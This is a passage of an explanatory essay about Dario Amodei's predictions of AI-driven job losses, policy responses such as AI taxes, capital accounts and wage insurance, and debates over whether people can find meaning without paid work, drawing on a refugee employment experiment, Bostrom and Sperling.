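The model does not give the probability of each scenario. It leaves out recessions, robots and the layoffs that follow when unemployed people spend less, any of which could push unemployment higher. It also omits government help for workers, which could keep unemployment lower. Some outside economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading.

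### Did he change his mind in May 2026?

Amodei sounded more hopeful by May 2026, when the period covered by his forecast began. At Anthropic's event for the financial industry that month, he appeared with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, and cited the Jevons effect. He credited the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok with recent versions of his 90% argument. He said companies can do the same work with fewer people or more work with the same people, though doing more takes creativity.

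But he warned that the speed of AI could strain the economy and produce "weird behaviors". Even if cheaper legal advice eventually creates work for more lawyers, clients first have to notice the lower price, and firms have to expand and train people. That could take ten years, which is too long for a junior lawyer who loses a job this year to wait.

Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the softer tone. New evidence may have changed Amodei's view, or talk of a "bloodbath" may have become too damaging while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon and facing uncertain regulation. According to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), Business Insider suggested that AI executives were softening their message because their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

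Both explanations assume a bigger change than there was. Amodei had been making the 90% argument since 2024, and in January 2026 he had also described companies' choice between cutting costs and doing more. In May, he changed the emphasis when speaking to an audience from the financial industry. Even if he did so to please investors, by June he was warning, in writing about policy, that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

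His audience probably explains his tone better than either theory. Critics have said both that alarm sells his products and that reassurance sells his shares, so it is hard to learn much from his motives. But he has an interest in how people see AI, which is a good reason to rely on the employment data instead of his tone.

### November and December 2026

In November 2026, Puri wrote that AI could replace growing numbers of entry-level workers "within the next five years". Counting from that article would put the deadline in November 2031, eighteen months later than the one Amodei gave in 2025.

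In early December, Amodei said that the risk to employment might limit how fast the United States can deploy AI, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*. He opposed a pause by the US industry alone, but thought a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined. In 2025, he had treated the speed of AI as largely beyond anyone's control, telling Axios that "you can't just step in front of the train and stop it". He now seems to think fear of job losses could slow it.

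## What would people live on, and find meaning in, without paid work?

If AI pushed most wages below what people need to live on, they would need income from somewhere else. In 2024, Amodei suggested four possibilities and said that all of them had plenty of problems:

- A large universal basic income. He suspected this would be only a small part of the answer.
- An economy of AI systems, which would give people resources according to what the systems thought worth rewarding. Their judgement would ultimately derive from human values.
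- "Whuffie points", a currency based on reputation in Cory Doctorow's novel *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*. People there gain Whuffie when others think well of them and lose it when others don't.
- Some way for people to stay economically valuable that the usual economic models don't predict.

Unlike a basic income, the AI economy and Whuffie would still require people to earn a living in a sense, by doing what machines or other people reward. That might preserve a feeling of achievement. But it would be hard on anyone who is unpopular, or who does good that nobody notices, like a man who spends years nursing his mother at home.

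### Taxing AI

In May 2025, Amodei suggested a more conventional idea to Axios, that perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from their models could go to the government, which would redistribute it. He admitted that this was against his own financial interest. Axios added that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as he expects.

That would take an enormous AI industry or a long time. In January 2026, Amodei imagined AI companies, chipmakers and businesses that build on AI earning about $3 trillion a year between them. Even if the 3% tax applied to all of that, it would raise $90 billion a year, or about $265 for each American. In *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, Sperling puts the cost of the politician Andrew Yang's proposed basic income at over $3 trillion a year. The tax could pay for a lot of retraining, but it couldn't replace most people's wages.

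In the same January essay, Amodei called for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies. He warned billionaires that if they don't support a good version, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He also suggested that companies made rich by AI might keep paying employees who no longer add economic value. This would help people who already work at such a company, but not graduates who can't get hired.

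### Plans for three levels of unemployment

In his June 2026 essay "Policy on the AI Exponential", Amodei argued that policy can give society time to work out how to live with AI. He wants governments to collect better data on job losses and to encourage employers to keep people. He also proposes wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If demand for labour falls permanently, he would consider universal capital accounts or a basic income, perhaps funded by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains.

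Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay, with measures for three levels of US unemployment:

- **About 5%.** The main measure is universal capital accounts. The federal government already funds accounts for children at birth. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and to workers in jobs exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults, and would let them hold shares in AI companies. The accounts need years to grow, so Anthropic wants to start before heavy job losses and admits that they wouldn't cushion losses that come soon.
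- **About 10%.** The main measure is longer unemployment insurance. Extensions would start automatically in every state, so that Congress wouldn't have to keep passing emergency laws. Anthropic would also support rules that slow the pace at which firms displace workers, provided that they bind every firm.
- **Above any historical peak.** The US rate reached about 25% in the Great Depression. Beyond that, the government would have to replace the lost income of a large share of the workforce for years. Benefits would gradually move from a proportion of people's old wages to a common minimum. Anthropic names a basic income, a public fund that invests in AI, and taxes on AI use as ideas to study, but doesn't yet endorse any of them.

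The framework has no separate plan for 20% unemployment, the top of Amodei's own forecast.

Measures that help at one level of unemployment may do harm at another. For example, a tax credit for firms that keep their staff makes sense if demand for those workers will recover. If it won't, the credit ties people's income more closely to jobs that are disappearing. Anthropic recognises this and expects to phase out some earlier measures if conditions get much worse. But at 10% unemployment, it may be very hard to tell whether the jobs are coming back.

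Paying for all this could also become harder as the need grows. The US taxes labour at about 26% and software and equipment at about 5%, according to research that Sperling cites. At those rates, if $100,000 of income shifts from wages to software, tax revenue falls from $26,000 to $5,000, just as a former employee may need support. This is why Anthropic thinks the government would need new kinds of tax.

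### Losing economic leverage

Even with a generous income, people without paid work might have less political power. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population as a whole. Workers can strike, and a government that relies on their taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. People living on a payment funded by a few AI companies would have nothing comparable to withhold. They could still vote, but Amodei fears that a small, extremely rich group could effectively control government policy.

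The form of the income therefore matters as well as the amount. A government can cut a basic income in its next budget, but would probably find it harder to confiscate shares people already own. That is an argument for capital accounts, although small shareholders have little influence over a company. Amodei also hopes rich people will give away much more, and he and Anthropic's other co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. But people who live on gifts depend on the donors, so philanthropy wouldn't restore their leverage.

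### Amodei's argument about meaning

In 2024, Amodei argued from four premises that people could find meaning without paid work.

Amodei begins by observing that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to bother them much. An amateur pianist keeps playing although thousands of professionals play better. So a task doesn't become meaningless just because AI could do it better. This argument is convincing but limited because, as he acknowledges, people who aren't the best can still contribute to the economy today, and may get meaning from that.

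People also enjoy many things that have no economic value. Amodei mentions video games, swimming, walking and talking to friends, and says he might spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster without caring that someone else is much faster. But enjoying something isn't quite the same as finding it meaningful, and he does these things in the time left over from running a company. Retirement is more like life without paid work, though many retired people feel they have earned their rest.

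Amodei's third premise is that meaning comes mostly from human relationships, not from economic labour. His argument depends heavily on this premise, because if it is true, people could lose every job to AI and still keep their main source of meaning. He states it as his opinion and gives no evidence. Work and relationships are also hard to separate, since many people make friends at work or take pride in providing for a family.

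Finally, people could still spend years on very difficult projects. Amodei compares these to research, trying to become a Hollywood actor or founding a company, and expects AI to make many more such projects possible. His examples are a little awkward, because an actor wants an audience, a founder wants customers and a researcher wants to discover something nobody knows, which isn't possible if AI already has the answer.

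Amodei concludes that whether AI could do a task better, or whether anyone pays for it, doesn't matter very much to whether the task is meaningful. In January 2026, he restated this more cautiously in a list of things that could go wrong. He wrote that people "simply need to break the link" between producing economic value and self-worth, but accepted that society might handle the change badly.

By June, Amodei was "very optimistic" again. He pointed out that people still devote their lives to chess, Go and climbing mountains, and others revere them for it, even though machines can do all of these better. He considers purpose more important than income, but he doesn't think policy can directly provide purpose.

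Chess is good evidence that an activity can survive after machines overtake people at it. It is weaker evidence that everyone could live this way, because only a few players can be famous. Most people would have to be content with something more modest, such as a club whose members care whether they win.

### Being needed

People don't have to be the best at something to be needed. A night-shift nurse may be average at her job, but her patients would suffer if nobody did it. If AI could do it equally well for almost nothing, they wouldn't need her, and she might miss being needed more than she'd miss the pay.

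The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning supports this objection. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Metz thinks a meaningful life requires a person to produce something of value in the world, which people whose efforts are entirely redundant can't do. Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that wouldn't be enough.

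The blogger Scott Alexander makes another reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, arguing that most people make no unique contribution even now. If a nurse resigns, the hospital will hire another. But the hospital still has to hire someone, whereas a fully automated hospital wouldn't.

The best reply comes from Amodei's premise about relationships. A woman who has lost her father wants her brother at the funeral, and a more eloquent stranger wouldn't do. She needs him because of who he is, so AI can't replace him by being more capable. This reply works well for people with close family or friends, but it offers much less to a lonely person whose job was the only place where anyone depended on them.

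### An experiment with work and cash

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, tested whether work does people good apart from the money. They recruited 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where the law doesn't allow refugees to take formal jobs, and assigned them at random to three groups for eight weeks:

- The work group earned 450 taka (about $5.30) a week for an average of three days' work. They walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day.
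- The cash group received the same 450 taka a week for answering a short weekly survey.
- The control group received 50 taka a week for answering the survey.

Hussam and colleagues combined measures such as depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth into one standardised index. Compared with the control group, work raised the index by 0.21, while cash raised it by only 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. People in the work group were also ten percentage points less likely to be depressed than those in the control group.

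At the end, the researchers offered the workers an extra week, and about 70% were willing to work it for nothing. About 55% chose unpaid work even when they could instead have had 200 taka for answering a brief survey, though the figure in the paper's abstract is 66%. That payment was slightly more than the refugees' average savings at the start, which were 195 taka.

The clearest explanation Hussam and colleagues found was that work made people feel more valuable to their families. This effect came almost entirely from men, whose sense of their standing in the family rose when they worked and fell when they received only cash. Women's rose in both cases. The researchers found little evidence that the benefit came from socialising or a more structured day.

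These results cast doubt on the idea that people can simply replace jobs with projects of their own. The refugees had plenty of free time and, as Hussam and colleagues point out, could have organised a similar activity themselves, but they didn't. It seems to have mattered that an employer wanted the work done.

But the experiment also supports part of Amodei's argument. Most of the workers were willing to continue without pay, so the task didn't need an economic reward to be worth doing. And if men felt worse about receiving cash because their community expects men to provide, they might feel less ashamed of being without a job in a world where hardly anyone had one.

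The numbers can't be applied directly to such a world, because the participants had fled mass violence, 78% of them were depressed, and they had few other things to do. The job was also part-time, fairly pleasant and lasted only two months. Hussam and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and warn against generalising to other places and kinds of work.

### When even leisure seems pointless

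Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers a more extreme future, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. According to Hammerton, Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and considers it a fairly superficial problem. In "deep redundancy", leisure loses much of its point too. People wouldn't need to exercise if tiny machines kept them fit while they slept, or to study if AI could put knowledge directly into their brains. Chace adds shopping, gardening and collecting antiques as examples.

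This threatens Amodei's examples, since people swim partly to stay healthy. It also threatens relationships. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that AI could become a "perfect parent substitute", so that parents who looked after their children themselves would be harming them slightly.

Alexander has a good reply for hobbies. People can already hire a helicopter to reach the top of Everest, but climbers don't, because they want to climb the mountain, and no machine can do that for them. Bostrom adds that people could give one another goals. For example, one person could arrange to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb makes a real difference to someone.

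Alexander finds this a little gimmicky and suggests, as a more natural version, a sports team whose community cares about the result. He also doubts that sport would stay exciting if scientists understood genes and training well enough to predict who would win.

Care is a harder case. Parents treasure a child's drawing because their own child made it, and a better picture by AI wouldn't replace it. But parents feed and teach children for the children's benefit. If AI did these things much better, good parents might feel obliged to step aside. They could still love their children and enjoy their company, but would have a smaller part in their lives.

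Bostrom's world may be thousands of years away, and it requires technology far beyond Amodei's definition of powerful AI. Bostrom is also optimistic about a world that has lost only paid work. He recommends a culture that educates people for leisure, including the arts, sport, nature and conversation. Schools could teach some of this, so policy may be able to do more about meaning than Amodei suggests.

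### Should governments protect work?

Sperling, a former economic adviser to President Clinton, thinks governments should protect work because it gives people dignity and a way to contribute. He opposes a universal basic income, partly because so much useful work remains undone for lack of money. American schools, for instance, have only one psychologist for every 1,127 pupils.

Sperling would use the gains from AI to create "double dignity jobs", which give dignity to both the worker and the person being helped. These include caring for disabled children and helping former prisoners find work. Twenty million such jobs at $75,000 each would cost $1.5 trillion a year, about half the cost of Yang's basic income.

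Some members of Congress want to do something similar. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill from August 2026 that would tax large AI companies on either their revenue or the value of the tokens (small units of text) their models process, whichever raises more. The tax on revenue would start at 3%, the rate Amodei suggested, and rise with unemployment. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction, childcare and elderly care. Representative Greg Casar, one of the sponsors, compares the plan to Franklin Roosevelt's employment programmes. Anthropic didn't respond when Fortune asked whether it supported such taxes.

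In its own framework, Anthropic says that "there is dignity in work" and that people are more than their jobs. If unemployment exceeded historical peaks, Anthropic would support more public spending on jobs that involve working with people, partly to fill staff shortages and partly to keep paid jobs available for those who want them. It admits that the second reason rests on a value judgement that not everyone shares.

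This conflicts somewhat with Amodei's wish to separate self-worth from economic value. A government could protect jobs now, while many people's self-respect depends on them, and expect that dependence to weaken over a generation. But the more it praises paid work, the worse people without it may feel. Making help depend on some effort or contribution is also popular with Americans, who preferred it by two to one in a survey Sperling cites about a future in which machines can do almost all paid work.

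A protected job is also more likely to feel worthwhile if someone needs it done, as is true of Sperling's examples today. If AI could eventually do those jobs better, they might become a way of keeping people busy, and the workers would probably notice. Sperling doubts this will happen in care and teaching, because he expects many people to keep wanting a human who can hug and encourage them.

The jobs wouldn't have to be full-time. The refugees in the experiment worked only about seven and a half hours a week, and Sperling would consider a shorter working week if AI reduces the demand for labour. An employer that needs 4,000 hours of work a week could hire 125 people for 32 hours each instead of 100 people for 40. But in the US it might have to provide health insurance for 25 more people, so the government would need to subsidise that insurance or separate it from employment.

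Sperling would also recognise serious unpaid care as a contribution, and in some cases pay for it. A father who looks after his disabled daughter could then receive an income for work she needs, even though no employer would hire him to do it.
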